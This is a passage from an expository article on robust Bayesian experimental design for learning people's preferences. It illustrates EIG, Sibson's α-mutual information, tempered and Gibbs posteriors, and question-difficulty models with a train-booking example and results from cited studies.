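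If the regression was right, the repeating design was 85% as efficient as the best one. Under the designer model, the usual design was only 7% as efficient as the repeating one. Most of that gap comes from an assumption about how widely the true averages vary. Overstall and McGree set the variance of these averages at 16 times the noise variance for a combination tried once. If the two variances were equal, the same formula would make the usual design about 59% as efficient as the repeating one.

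### Adding a flexible correction

A designer who can't say how the model might be wrong can add a *discrepancy term*, an unknown function that absorbs whatever the model gets wrong. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. For the booking program, the utility of a train would become

u(train) = utility from price and duration + δ(train)

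where δ is the correction. If δ can depend on the departure time, the program can discover that a customer avoids night trains without anyone having thought of it.

Overstall and McGree used such a term in the designer model for an experiment on the speed of a chemical reaction, where the program chose 20 concentrations to test. The design that allowed for discrepancy spread its measurements more widely. When there was a discrepancy, the ordinary design was 86% as efficient as this robust one. When there wasn't, the robust design was 80% as efficient as the ordinary one. The robust design therefore lost about as much efficiency in one case as it gained in the other, so whether it is worth using depends on how likely the formula is to be wrong.

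A flexible term also needs more answers, because the program has to learn a whole function on top of the preference weights. It also makes it less clear what counts as a preference. δ could absorb an aversion to night trains, which is part of what the customer wants, or a habit of tapping the first train on the list, which isn't, and the customer's choices alone may not show which it is.

The distinction affects which questions the program asks. If it treats δ as a nuisance, a choice between a day train and a night train with the same price and duration has an EIG of zero at first, as before, because the answer reveals only δ. The question becomes valuable later if the customer turns down a cheap night train, since this could mean either that they don't mind paying more or that they don't like travelling at night. If the program counts δ as part of the preferences, the question has a positive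 EIG from the start.

*Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026), which deals with models of physical systems, resolves this kind of ambiguity by having the model's own parameters explain as much of the data as they can and leaving the rest to the Gaussian process. However, if the correct parameters consistently predict values that are too high, the method will select incorrect ones that fit the data. In the booking example, the selected parameters might imply that the customer doesn't care about price. The paper describes expert knowledge as critical for preventing such mistakes.

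### A wrong prior and a wrong response model

All these methods require additional priors over models, noise levels or corrections, and those priors can be wrong too. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* points out that EIG's ranking of experiments is sensitive to the prior. With equal weights on β = 1 and β = 10, a program that starts with a 95% probability that the customer is thrifty asks question N, which scores 0.06 bits against 0.04 for F. If it starts with a 95% probability that the customer is hurried, it asks F, which scores 0.07 bits against 0.06 for N.

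Answers can correct a wrong prior, though, but not a wrong response model. Suppose the program uses the correct β of 1 but gives a customer who is actually hurried a 95% prior probability of being thrifty. Each fast-train answer to question F nearly doubles the odds that the customer is hurried, so five in a row make hurried the more likely type. A hurried customer gives five such answers in a row 78% of the time.

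A tiny error in the response model needn't have much effect on the scores. *Stability estimates for the expected utility in Bayesian optimal experimental design* proves that a slight change in the likelihood changes the expected utility only slightly, for all designs at once. But the program calculates expected utility in advance, and the error's effect on its conclusions can still build up as it updates on one answer after another.

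In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman and colleagues tested wrong priors in simulations. Adaptive questions still did better than other designs at estimating the parameters of a known model. But when the goal was to find out which of several models was right, a wrong prior could favour the wrong model, and adaptive questions made this worse.

The difference arises because a set of preferences with a known β makes fixed predictions, whereas a model with an unknown β averages its predictions over a prior on β, so they are wrong if the prior is wrong. Suppose a program knows a customer is hurried and compares two explanations of their answers. The first is Boltzmann choice without lapses, with a 95% prior probability that β is 10 and 5% that it is 1. The second is β = 10 with lapses one time in ten. If the customer has β = 1 and no lapses, the first explanation is right. But a slow-train answer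 to question N favours the second by 2.2 to 1, because the prior on β made that answer very unlikely under the first. After another slow-train answer, the two answers together would favour the first, because the program would already have raised its probability that β is 1.

Averaging over β therefore makes the prior on β part of the response model. An error in that prior can mislead the program just as an error in the formula can, but the answers can correct the prior.

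Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, asked which criteria for choosing questions can tolerate a wrong prior. They measured the error as the sum of the absolute differences between the right and wrong priors' probabilities. Suppose the score a criterion maximises is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that it changes by no more than a fixed multiple of this sum. Then an algorithm that comes close to the best possible score with the right prior will also come close with a slightly wrong one. Without this property, an arbitrarily small error in the prior can make even an algorithm that finds the exact optimum perform badly.

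One algorithm they cover picks the question for which a random guess, drawn from the program's own forecast, is most likely to be wrong. It aims to rule out hypotheses with as much total prior probability as possible. It achieves at least 63% of the best possible score if the prior is right, but a wrong prior lowers that guarantee by about 3.3 times its distance from the right one. Scores can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing once the distance reaches 0.2, the distance between a fifty-fifty prior and a sixty-forty one. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

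The result also doesn't cover EIG, for two reasons. First, any score that satisfies the condition has an upper limit, but the information in an answer grows without bound as the answer's probability approaches zero. Second, the framework assumes that each hypothesis fixes the answer to every question. A program can convert a noisy response model into a prior over complete sets of answers, but the program then learns to predict the answers rather than the preferences behind them.

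Cuong and colleagues suggest that designers who can't settle on one prior mix several with equal weight. They prove that a similar guarantee holds when the mixture includes the true prior, and the mixture performed reasonably well in their experiments.

### Questions that would reveal the error

A program can also look for evidence that its model is wrong. Expected discriminatory information, or EDI, the second measure from Catanach and Das, compares the forecast of the assumed model with that of an alternative:

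EDI(x) = average over y of log₂( p_alternative(y | x) / p_assumed(y | x) )

where the answers y come from the alternative model. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, and it shows how strongly the answer should count against the assumed model if the alternative is true. Both forecasts are averaged over preferences, so the two models needn't even have the same parameters.

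For the night-train question, the assumed model predicts that 50% of customers will take the day train. If the alternative model predicts 88%, the EDI is 0.47 bits.

A wrong noise level is harder to detect. Both values of β give the same fifty-fifty forecast for question N, so the EDI of asking it once is zero. Asking question F once has an EDI of 0.002 bits. But if the program asks N twice, a customer with β = 10 will give two different answers about 1% of the time, and a customer with β = 1 will do so 47% of the time. The EDI of the pair is 1.94 bits.

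Catanach and Das illustrate the trade-off between EIG and EDI with a weight on a spring. The assumed model has one weight, but a second, hidden weight may be attached. Measuring only the first weight's speed gives the most information about its motion, while measuring a mixture of speed and position is better at revealing the second weight. They don't know how stiff the hidden weight's spring is, so they average the EDI over a range of possible values.

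The booking program would run this check by repeating a question. If it assumes β = 10, the expected information gain about the customer's type from asking N again is only 0.04 bits, so the program is unlikely to repeat N unless the designer includes EDI in the score.

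## Can questions be chosen to hold up in the worst case?

Averaging over response models works well only if the program's list includes a model that is nearly right. Worst-case methods don't need a list. They assume that people may answer in any way that isn't too far from the program's model, and they choose the question that would still be most informative in the least favourable case. In simulations so far, these methods have helped mainly by making the program draw more cautious conclusions from the answers. They have usually had less effect on which questions it asks, and the best-developed version still picks the wrong one of the two train questions.

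### A game against nature

Abdulsamad and colleagues model the choice of question as a game between an experimenter and an opponent called nature. The experimenter commits to a way of choosing questions. Nature sees this and then decides how people really answer, to make the questions as uninformative as possible. The experimenter's best choice is the one that yields the most information in this worst case.

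The game is only useful if nature's choices are limited. Without a limit, nature can make every customer answer by tossing a coin, whatever they prefer and whatever the question. Every question then yields zero bits, so the experimenter has no reason to choose one over another.

The solution is to let nature choose only from an *ambiguity set*, which contains the models within a stated distance of the assumed one. Abdulsamad and colleagues measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(θ, y | x) is the assumed joint probability of preferences and answers, nature can pick any alternative q for which

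Σ q(θ, y | x) · log₂( q(θ, y | x) / p(θ, y | x) ) ≤ ρ

where the sum runs over all preferences and answers. The budget ρ expresses how wrong the designer thinks the model might be. Because q covers preferences and answers together, nature can interfere with both the prior and the response model. If the program mixes several questions, the budget applies to their average, so nature can spend more of it on spoiling the informative ones.

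### The criterion that comes out

Finding the worst q directly would be hard, but the problem has a neat solution. Instead of giving nature a fixed budget, suppose it pays a price of λ for each unit of divergence, and minimises the information gained plus the price paid. A high price keeps nature close to the assumed model, so it corresponds to a small budget. Abdulsamad and colleagues define α = λ / (1 + λ), which lies between 0 and 1, and show that the value of question x is then

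I_α(x) = α/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ_y [ Σ_θ p(θ) · p(y | θ, x)^α ]^(1/α)

This quantity is *Sibson's α-mutual information*, which Robin Sibson introduced in 1969. As α approaches 1, nature loses its influence and the formula becomes ordinary EIG. As α approaches 0, every question's score falls to zero, as in the game without limits.

When α is close to 1, the score is approximately

I_α(x) ≈ EIG(x) − (1 − α)/2 · variance of the gain

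with information measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The gain here is the change in the log-probability of the true preferences, which varies with the preferences and the answer. The criterion therefore penalises a question that usually teaches the program a lot but sometimes badly misleads it. That sounds like just the right protection against near-ties, but the program computes the variance from its assumed model.

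In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the score equals the ordinary EIG of a program that assumes a noise variance 1/α times as large, or ten times as large when α = 0.1. Using the score is therefore equivalent to assuming more noise, a remedy Sloman and colleagues tried, and has the same limitation. A booking program that fits a straight line to ratings of train delays, choosing one question at a time, would still ask only about the shortest and longest delays.

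### The two train questions again

Suppose the program assumes β = 10, but the customer's true β is 1. It should ask question F, where the trains are far apart, but EIG favours question N, the near-tie.

For N, Sibson's measure with α = 0.5 is calculated as follows. The assumed probabilities of one answer are 0.993 for one type of customer and 0.007 for the other. Their square roots average 0.54, and squaring that gives 0.29. The other answer also gives 0.29, so the sum is 0.58, and the score is −log₂ 0.58 = 0.78 bits. The table shows the scores for other values of α.

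| α | Score of N (bits) | Score of F (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary EIG) | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

More caution lowers both scores but never puts F ahead. In fact, N's score goes from three times F's to nearly five times.

The variance penalty doesn't help because the assumed model gives the two questions similar variances, 0.17 squared nats for N and 0.16 for F. For real customers with β = 1, the variance of N is 5.9, about 35 times what the program calculates.

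Measured against nature's budget, N looks harder to spoil than F because the program is so overconfident about N. Making F worthless only requires every customer to take the fast train. The program already predicted this for hurried customers and gave it a 50% chance for thrifty ones, so the change uses only 0.5 bits of divergence. Making N worthless requires turning every answer into a coin flip. The program gives customers almost no chance of choosing the worse train in N, so this change uses 2.6 bits.

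A designer could set the budget at 1.78 bits, just enough to include customers with β = 1 on question N. The worst case for N within that budget is that customers are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so its worst-case value is 0.04 bits, the same value a correct model would give it. But the budget is more than enough to make F worthless, so the program still asks N, even though F would yield 0.21 bits from customers with β = 1. The scenario that makes F worthless, in which thrifty customers always pay for the fast train, is unrelated to noisy choice.

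This ambiguity set contains every departure of a given size and doesn't reflect that people are less consistent on close calls. A designer who knows this can use a narrower set. If only β may vary, anywhere between 1 and 10, the worst case for either question is β = 1, so the program asks F. In this example, planning for the worst case means assuming the lowest plausible β, much as Ghosal and colleagues recommend. It has the same drawback, which is that the program learns more slowly than it could if the customer's β is high.

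### Counting each answer for less

The game also tells the program how to update on the answer. Under nature's worst choice, the correct posterior is

q(θ | y, x) ∝ p(θ) · p(y | θ, x)^α

This is a *tempered posterior*, in which each answer counts for less than it would under Bayes' rule. For example, if a website shows a page to 100 visitors and α is 0.1, the program updates as though it had seen 10 visitors, with the same share making a purchase.

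Raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 corrects the update for question N exactly. Under the assumed model, an answer favours one type by 148 to 1. The tenth root of 148 is 1.65, which is the correct ratio for β = 1. The program's probability for that type therefore rises from 50% to 62% instead of to 99.3%. Its realised gain rises from −1.73 bits to 0.04, the most it could get from this question.

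A power of 0.1 only partly corrects the error on question F. A slow-train answer now favours thrifty by 19 to 1, down from 5 trillion to 1, but the correct ratio is about 11 to 1. A fast-train answer now raises the odds that the customer is hurried by only 7%, when it should nearly double them. The realised gain still improves from −0.68 bits to 0.16, compared with 0.21 for a correct model.

Repeated questions still lead the program to the wrong conclusion. A hurried customer with β = 1 takes the slow train in F about one time in 21. Twenty fast-train answers now together raise the odds that the customer is hurried by a factor of 4, but the one slow-train answer cuts them by a factor of 19. The odds therefore still move toward thrifty, only ten times more slowly. Any fixed power has this limitation because it multiplies every change in the log-odds by the same number, so it can't reverse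 the direction of the drift.

Lowering β would have worked for both questions. If we raise the two Boltzmann probabilities to a power of 0.1 and rescale them to add up to 1, we get Boltzmann choice with a β of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The tempered posterior leaves out the rescaling. The missing factor cancels for N because it is the same for both types of customer, but not for F, where it is 1.05 for hurried customers and 1.87 for thrifty ones. Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that such a factor can change both the conclusions and the ranking of experiments. The factor matters here because tempering is a general way to trust a model less, whereas lowering β corrects a particular fault in it.

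### Better inference or better questions?

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested their method on two simple problems, each with a wrong noise model. In the first, a program estimated a straight line from measurements at points it chose. It assumed Gaussian noise, and the real noise had the same centre but heavier tails, so extreme readings were more common than the program assumed. The second was an *A/B test*, in which the program divides people between two variants and counts how many respond to each. The program assumed a fixed response rate for each variant, but the real rate varied from one experiment to the next.

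The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the final estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments. "Chosen" means the program maximised Sibson's measure with the value of α shown. The program always used the same α for its updates.

| α | Line, random points | Line, chosen points | A/B test, random split | A/B test, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
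| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

For the straight line, choosing the points well mattered far more than robustness. Well-chosen points cut the error by 62% even with ordinary EIG and Bayesian updating, and robustness then cut it by another 4%. With random points, tempering alone cut the error by about a third, perhaps because badly placed measurements leave the line poorly determined, so relying more on the prior helps.

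In the A/B test, robust updating and robust design together reduced the error by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071. These figures don't show how much of the reduction was due to the design, because α changed both at once. A second comparison, with 100 participants, helps to separate the two. It includes a rival criterion, the Gibbs EIG of Barlas and colleagues, which uses the same tempered posterior. With α = 0.147, Gibbs EIG chose nearly the same split as ordinary EIG, with 39 people in the first group instead of 41. Its error was 0.076, compared with 0.071 for Sibson's measure. Most of the improvement on 0.106 therefore came from the updating, and only about a seventh from the different split.

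The split chosen using Sibson's measure with α at 0.147 or below put nobody in the first group and all 100 people in the second. This lowered the average error across the two rates, but it gave no information about the first variant. Someone running an A/B test to find the better variant would probably not want that design.

With ordinary Bayesian updating, the program's stated ranges contained the truth much less often than they should have, and tempering narrowed the gap. In both problems, some α below 1 gave lower errors than ordinary EIG, but the best value differed. The straight-line error kept falling as α decreased to the lowest value in the table, while the A/B error was smallest at α = 0.115.

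### A worst case over the prior alone

*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* presents an earlier method in which only the prior can vary in the worst case. The ambiguity set contains distributions over the preferences that are close to the original prior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. To keep the problem easy to solve, the method minimises an approximation to EIG that is linear in the prior over this set.

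The method also makes the calculation of EIG more stable. Programs usually estimate EIG from a random sample of possible preferences, and an unlucky sample distorts the estimate in much the same way as a slightly wrong prior. The robust score combines the sampled values with a smooth formula that gives more weight to the low ones. In numerical tests with three common ways of estimating EIG, the score seemed to compensate for using too few samples.

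Choosing questions for the worst-case prior can't correct a wrong response model, because only the prior varies and the model of how people answer stays fixed. In the train example, the score is linear in the prior if we hold the program's forecast of the answers fixed. F is worth 0.42 bits if the customer is hurried and 0.21 if they are thrifty, so the worst prior can lower its score from 0.31 bits to no less than 0.21. N is worth 0.94 bits for either type, so its score doesn't change. The program still asks N, which now leads F by a wider margin.

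### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Barlas and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't involve a worst case. They replace the likelihood with a *loss*, a number that measures how badly an answer fits a set of preferences. The update becomes

new belief(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp( −ω · loss(θ, y, x) )

which statisticians call a *Gibbs posterior*. The learning rate, ω, sets how much each answer counts. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, this is a tempered posterior with power ω, and at ω = 1 it is Bayes' rule. Other losses can do more than that. They can, for instance, give less weight to an answer that looks like an error while taking the others at face value.

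The *Gibbs EIG* of a question is the average divergence between the Gibbs posterior and the prior, with each answer weighted in proportion to Σ_θ p(θ) · exp(−ω · loss). An answer that is suspect under the loss therefore counts for less both in choosing the question and in the update.

For the train questions, the Gibbs EIG can select the right question when Sibson's measure does not. With β = 10, the negative log-probability as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the Gibbs EIG is 0.24 bits for F and 0.04 for N, so the program correctly asks F. The two criteria differ because Sibson's measure gives more weight to the least informative answer a question might get. For F, that is a fast-train answer, which provides almost no information. The Gibbs EIG is a plain average, so it does not discount the informative slow-train answer. But F scores higher than N only when the learning rate is below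 about 0.3. At 0.5, the program still asks N.

Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems. The first was to fit a straight line, and the second was to learn how a drug's concentration changes over time from five blood samples. The third was the search for two hidden objects described earlier. In the fourth, the program had ten questions to learn what a simulated agent wanted. For each question, the agent compared two baskets of goods and marked its preference on a sliding scale from 0 to 1.

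The table shows the prediction errors when the researchers corrupted 30 to 50% of the results, depending on the problem. The error is the root mean squared error for the baskets and the maximum mean discrepancy for the other problems, which measures how far the predicted distribution of outcomes is from the real one. "Robust" means updating with a loss.

| Problem | EIG, Bayesian updating | EIG, robust updating | Gibbs EIG, robust updating | Random, robust updating |
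|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.548 | 0.499 | 0.480 | 0.573 |
| Drug concentration | 0.516 | 0.399 | 0.367 | 0.424 |
| Hidden objects | 0.124 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| Baskets of goods | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.155 |

In the first three problems, robust updating accounts for 70 to 90% of the improvement, and better choices of experiment account for the rest. Choosing experiments by the Gibbs EIG also worked better than choosing them at random in all three.

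The results are different for the basket problem, which is the closest to preference learning. Robust updating alone improved performance slightly, and changing the questions improved it more. But random questions did about as well as those chosen by the Gibbs EIG, and both did better than those chosen by ordinary EIG. Even when the model was right, random questions with robust updating had a slightly lower error (0.131) than the full method (0.139) or ordinary EIG with Bayesian updating (0.144), although these differences could be due to chance.

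The method helped less when the assumed amount or shape of the noise was wrong but no results were corrupted. In the drug problem, the discrepancy fell from 0.237 to 0.204. In the search for hidden objects, it didn't fall at all. For the baskets, the real noise was four or ten times the assumed level, and the error fell from 0.346 to 0.322, which could easily be due to chance. A wrong assumption about noise is the kind of mistake most like an overstated β, so these results give little reason to expect that the method would help the booking program.

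The results also depend on the measure of success. In the drug problem with corrupted samples, robust methods had a lower discrepancy and gave higher probabilities to the actual outcomes, but their root mean squared error was higher, at 3.03 compared with 1.92 for ordinary EIG. Barlas and colleagues put more weight on the discrepancy because it compares whole distributions.

### Which losses work for a choice between two options?

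The strongest results with corrupted data came from a loss called *weighted score matching*. It uses the rate at which the log-probability changes with small changes in the outcome, and gives less weight to outcomes far from the prediction. That works for a blood concentration, which can be a little higher or lower, but not for a choice between two trains, which has no intermediate outcomes. Barlas and colleagues couldn't use it even for the baskets, because the model cuts off answers at the ends of the scale and so isn't differentiable. They used tempering there instead.

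They list several other losses that don't require a differentiable model. One family, the *β-divergences*, is promising for choices between two options. (The β in the name has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) With a setting b above zero, the loss for answer y is

loss = −p(y)^b / b + Σ p(y′)^(1+b) / (1 + b)

where each p is the assumed probability of an answer from a person with preferences θ, and the sum covers both possible answers. As b approaches zero, this becomes the usual negative log-probability, apart from a constant. The important difference is that the usual loss grows without limit as an answer becomes less probable, while this one doesn't. A single surprising answer can therefore do only limited damage.

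Under the limited loss, with an assumed β of 10, b = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, a slow-train answer to question F favours thrifty by 5 to 1 instead of 5 trillion to 1, and a fast-train answer favours hurried by about 1.5 to 1. With twenty fast-train answers for every slow one, the program eventually identifies a hurried customer correctly, which tempering couldn't achieve with any power. On question N, the limited loss does worse than tempering. The program remains overconfident, because one answer favours the indicated type by 6 to 1 when the correct ratio is 1.65 to 1, and the realised gain is −0.21 bits.

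Barlas and colleagues didn't test this loss, and they note that its setting is hard to choose. They also list two losses that use a measure of similarity between outcomes to compare the model's predictions with the data as a whole. Both depend heavily on that measure, and one takes more computation.

### Protecting the decision

A program often collects a person's preferences only to make a good choice for them. When the booking program recommends a train, it doesn't need a precise estimate of how much the customer cares about price if the same train would be best under any plausible estimate. But a confident recommendation can be wrong if the model leaves out something that would reverse it, such as a dislike of night trains.

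Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, develop a criterion for choosing experiments that lead to a decision which stays good under the worst plausible values of hidden or poorly modelled influences. They represent these influences as variables under an opponent's control. On synthetic and real scientific data, existing decision-focused methods could quickly produce high confidence in a fragile decision. The new criterion led to decisions that were much more stable when the hidden influences varied.

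This avoids one weakness of the ambiguity sets above, because the designer says what might go wrong instead of giving only a distance. But the designer has to think of the right influences. The experiments weren't about people's preferences, so we don't yet know how well the criterion would work for choosing preference questions.

### How cautious should the program be?

Preparing for the worst case can make a program too cautious. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest exploring other approaches to robust decisions. In the drug problem, caution led to a worse result when the model was right. The discrepancy was 0.348 with the score-matching version of the Gibbs method, compared with 0.111 with ordinary EIG. Barlas and colleagues attribute the gap to slower learning, and higher learning rates reduced it.

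Designers also have to choose the degree of caution before they see any answers. Abdulsamad and colleagues reply that α is a modelling choice like the prior, and expresses how far the designer trusts the model. But nothing in the method corrects a wrong α, whereas more answers normally correct a wrong prior. The researchers say that how to adjust α as data come in is an open problem. For question N, the ideal power was 0.1 because the assumed β was ten times too high, so a designer who knew the right power could have used the right β instead.

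A robust method can do worse than the one it replaces if it is poorly tuned. In the drug problem with half the samples corrupted, a learning rate of 0.2 gave a discrepancy of 0.367, compared with 0.516 for ordinary EIG, but a rate of 0.6 gave 0.794. Barlas and colleagues chose the low rate because they knew corrupted samples would be common, which an experimenter usually wouldn't know. They advise higher rates when the prior may be poor and lower rates when the prior is good but the model is doubtful. They also say the field needs a method for setting the rate in experimental design.

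The two groups also disagree about what justifies a robust criterion. Abdulsamad and colleagues call the Gibbs approach ad hoc because it adds the altered posterior by hand, whereas theirs follows from a single worst-case principle. They also objected that the first version of the Gibbs EIG used weights that didn't add up to 1, which could change the ranking of experiments. Barlas and colleagues have since normalised the weights, and the two criteria now agree exactly for linear regression. But they object that the worst-case method only leads to tempering, so it can't use losses designed for a particular problem such as outliers.

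Neither group has tested its method on real people's choices. The closest test is the simulated basket comparisons, which used a sliding scale. Choosing the baskets and updating on the answer took about 13 minutes per question, although ordinary EIG took nearly as long. Abdulsamad and colleagues haven't yet extended their method to plan several questions ahead.

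## Can questions be designed so that people answer as the model assumes?

Worst-case methods try to limit the damage from errors in the response model. A designer can also try to reduce those errors by asking questions that people find easy or by telling people how to answer. In small studies, people found such questions easier, and programs learned more from their answers. But the program usually uses the response model to predict which questions are easy, and that model may be wrong. Instructions can also change what an answer means.

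### Easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person would like it to move, when the ideal could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s splits the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

In 2019, a popular criterion called *volume removal* favoured questions like this one. It looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most possible preferences. With two options, its score is

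volume removal(x) = 2 · p · (1 − p)

where p is the program's forecast that the person will pick the first option. The score is highest when p is 50%, whatever the reason. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical options therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the answer reveals nothing. For two options, volume removal ranks questions exactly as maximum entropy sampling does, and it has the same fault of ignoring how unsure the person will be. It worked in practice, they argue, only because programs usually failed to find the top-scoring question and settled for a more informative one.

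EIG subtracts the person's own uncertainty. If the options are identical, that uncertainty is one bit for any β, so the EIG is zero. If they are only nearly identical, the EIG depends on the assumed β. The table gives the EIG in bits for two questions about speed, assuming utility falls by 1 for each m/s away from the person's ideal.

| Assumed β | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 2.5 or 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.74 |
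| 10 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

At β = 50, the easy question has practically no advantage in expected information gain (EIG). Choosing questions by EIG always avoids identical options, but it avoids nearly identical ones only if the assumed noise is roughly right.

In four simulated tasks, EIG learned faster than volume removal and led to fewer wrong answers. It also led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. The simulated people followed the same choice model as the program, so its response model was correct. The methods were then tested with real people, 15 in two of the simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. They answered 15 questions each from EIG and volume removal without knowing which was which, and found the EIG questions easier in all three tasks. In the two tasks where the researchers asked, people also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned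 through EIG. EIG has since become the standard baseline for newer methods. No real people answered random questions in these studies, so the results don't show how much people gain from EIG's easier questions compared with random ones.

Bıyık and colleagues also let the program stop once no question's EIG exceeds the penalty for asking it. This rule has the same weakness. Suppose a booking program assumes β = 10 and sets a penalty of 0.05 bits per question. After one answer to question N, the near-tie between two trains, it assigns 99.3% probability to one customer type, and neither N nor F has an EIG above 0.04 bits, so it stops. If the true β is 1, there is a 38% chance that this type is wrong.

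### An "about equal" answer

A person who can't choose between two options could be allowed to say so. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", and a parameter δ for the smallest difference the person can perceive. If g is β times the utility gap in favour of A, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g)) and P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

and the rest of the probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, the value they used in their main simulations, a person answers "about equal" 46% of the time when the options are exactly tied and 10% of the time when g is 3. The extra answer reduced mistakes and made learning faster, even when the program had to estimate δ.

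It would also help the overconfident booking program. Suppose δ is 1, the program assumes β = 10, and the true β is 1. A customer now answers "about equal" to question N 44% of the time. Hurried and thrifty customers are equally likely to say this, so the answer doesn't change the program's belief about the customer's type. The realised gain improves from −1.73 bits to −1.02, which is still a loss.

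The third answer is more useful for detecting a wrong β. With only two possible answers, asking N once gives no evidence about β. With three, the program's model gives "about equal" a probability of only 1.6%, so that answer is strong evidence that customers are noisier than assumed. The expected discriminatory information of a single question rises from zero to 1.67 bits. The program benefits only if it treats β as unknown.

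The user studies left out the "about equal" option. Real people might also choose it to avoid the effort of comparing, which would be a new kind of lapse.

### Pairs neither too close nor too far apart

Some pairs are hard because the options have little in common, which the response model from Nadagouda and colleagues allows for. It treats each option, and the person's ideal, as a point in space, and assumes that the person prefers the option nearer the ideal. Let a and b be the squared distances from the ideal to A and B. The person judges each of these with a random error whose standard deviation is σ₀ times the squared distance itself, which leads to

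P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a) / (σ₀ · √(a² + b²))))

Suppose the robot's best guess of the ideal speed is 5 m/s and the true ideal is 6 m/s. The table compares this model, with σ₀ = 0.3, to one with constant noise.

| Choice | Picks the better speed, constant noise | Picks the better speed, noise grows with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 60% | 71% |
| 4 or 6 m/s | 98% | 97% |
| 0 or 10 m/s | almost 100% | 84% |

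Under the new model, the two options in the most informative pair lie on either side of the program's best guess of the ideal, along the direction where the program is least certain. Each option's distance from the guess is roughly the program's overall uncertainty about the ideal, so the options move closer together as the program learns.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested this in three settings. With synthetic data, their method located the ideal more accurately than random questions did. It also beat an earlier method for generating questions when there was more noise, but not when there was almost none. On choices that three people had made between summaries of Reddit posts, the method predicted preferences about as well as a search that scored every available pair, and took much less time. Finally, an automated judge compared settings for a simulated robot that had to follow a path, and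 the method led to the smallest tracking errors.

That judge was nearly certain whenever one path was much better, no matter how different the two paths were. So the program had the wrong response model, but its questions still did better than random ones. This is an encouraging sign that the method can tolerate a wrong response model, but it isn't evidence for the model itself. None of the three tests changed only the response model, so they don't show how much it contributed.

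Economists have better evidence that dissimilar options are hard to compare. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that a comparison gets easier as the difference in value grows relative to the dissimilarity of the options. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, but a plan at $32 and $1.60 is much harder to compare with either. In their experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated problem when the trade-offs were most complex than when they were simplest.

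This supports the idea that noise grows with dissimilarity, but not the formula above, which measures distance from the ideal rather than between the options. Take two trains that differ only in price, at $200 and $220, for a customer whose ideal price is zero. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, this choice is easy because there is no tradeoff. But with σ₀ = 0.3, the formula predicts that the customer picks the cheaper train only 61% of the time.

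The formula can also fail on close pairs. It depends only on the ratio of a to b, so shrinking both distances by the same factor doesn't change its prediction. For someone whose ideal speed is exactly 5.1 m/s, it predicts a 97% chance of picking 5.1 over 4.9 m/s, the choice that Bıyık and colleagues considered impossible to make.

A designer who estimates the difficulty of questions from pooled answers could mistake disagreement between people for noise. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment where people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes and choices depended only on utility gaps, the last figure should have been at least 84%. The lower figure could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but it could also arise if some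 people prefer fruit and nobody makes mistakes. In this experiment and one on judging images, differences between people explained the pattern well without any variation in difficulty. Asking the same person the same question twice, as in Shubatt and Yang's data, gives more direct evidence of noise.

### Telling people what to focus on

Merker and colleagues consider a robot that has learned from demonstrations by someone who overlooked part of the task. The robot can become confident in a wrong belief about the overlooked feature. Questions about that feature then have low EIG, and the robot's first questions are used to correct the mistake.

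Their method sorts the features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. The robot looks for neglected features in the variation among the demonstrations, a technique from the group's earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), and a language model picks out the irrelevant ones. The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, replaces its belief about the neglected ones with a flat prior, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the unchanged EIG criterion selects questions about them.

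The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. To match, it adjusts the separate β of each feature in its response model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ · wₗ · (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B))))

where wₗ is the weight of feature l, and φₗ(A) and φₗ(B) are its values for the two options. After an explanation, the program sets βₗ to zero for every feature it didn't mention.

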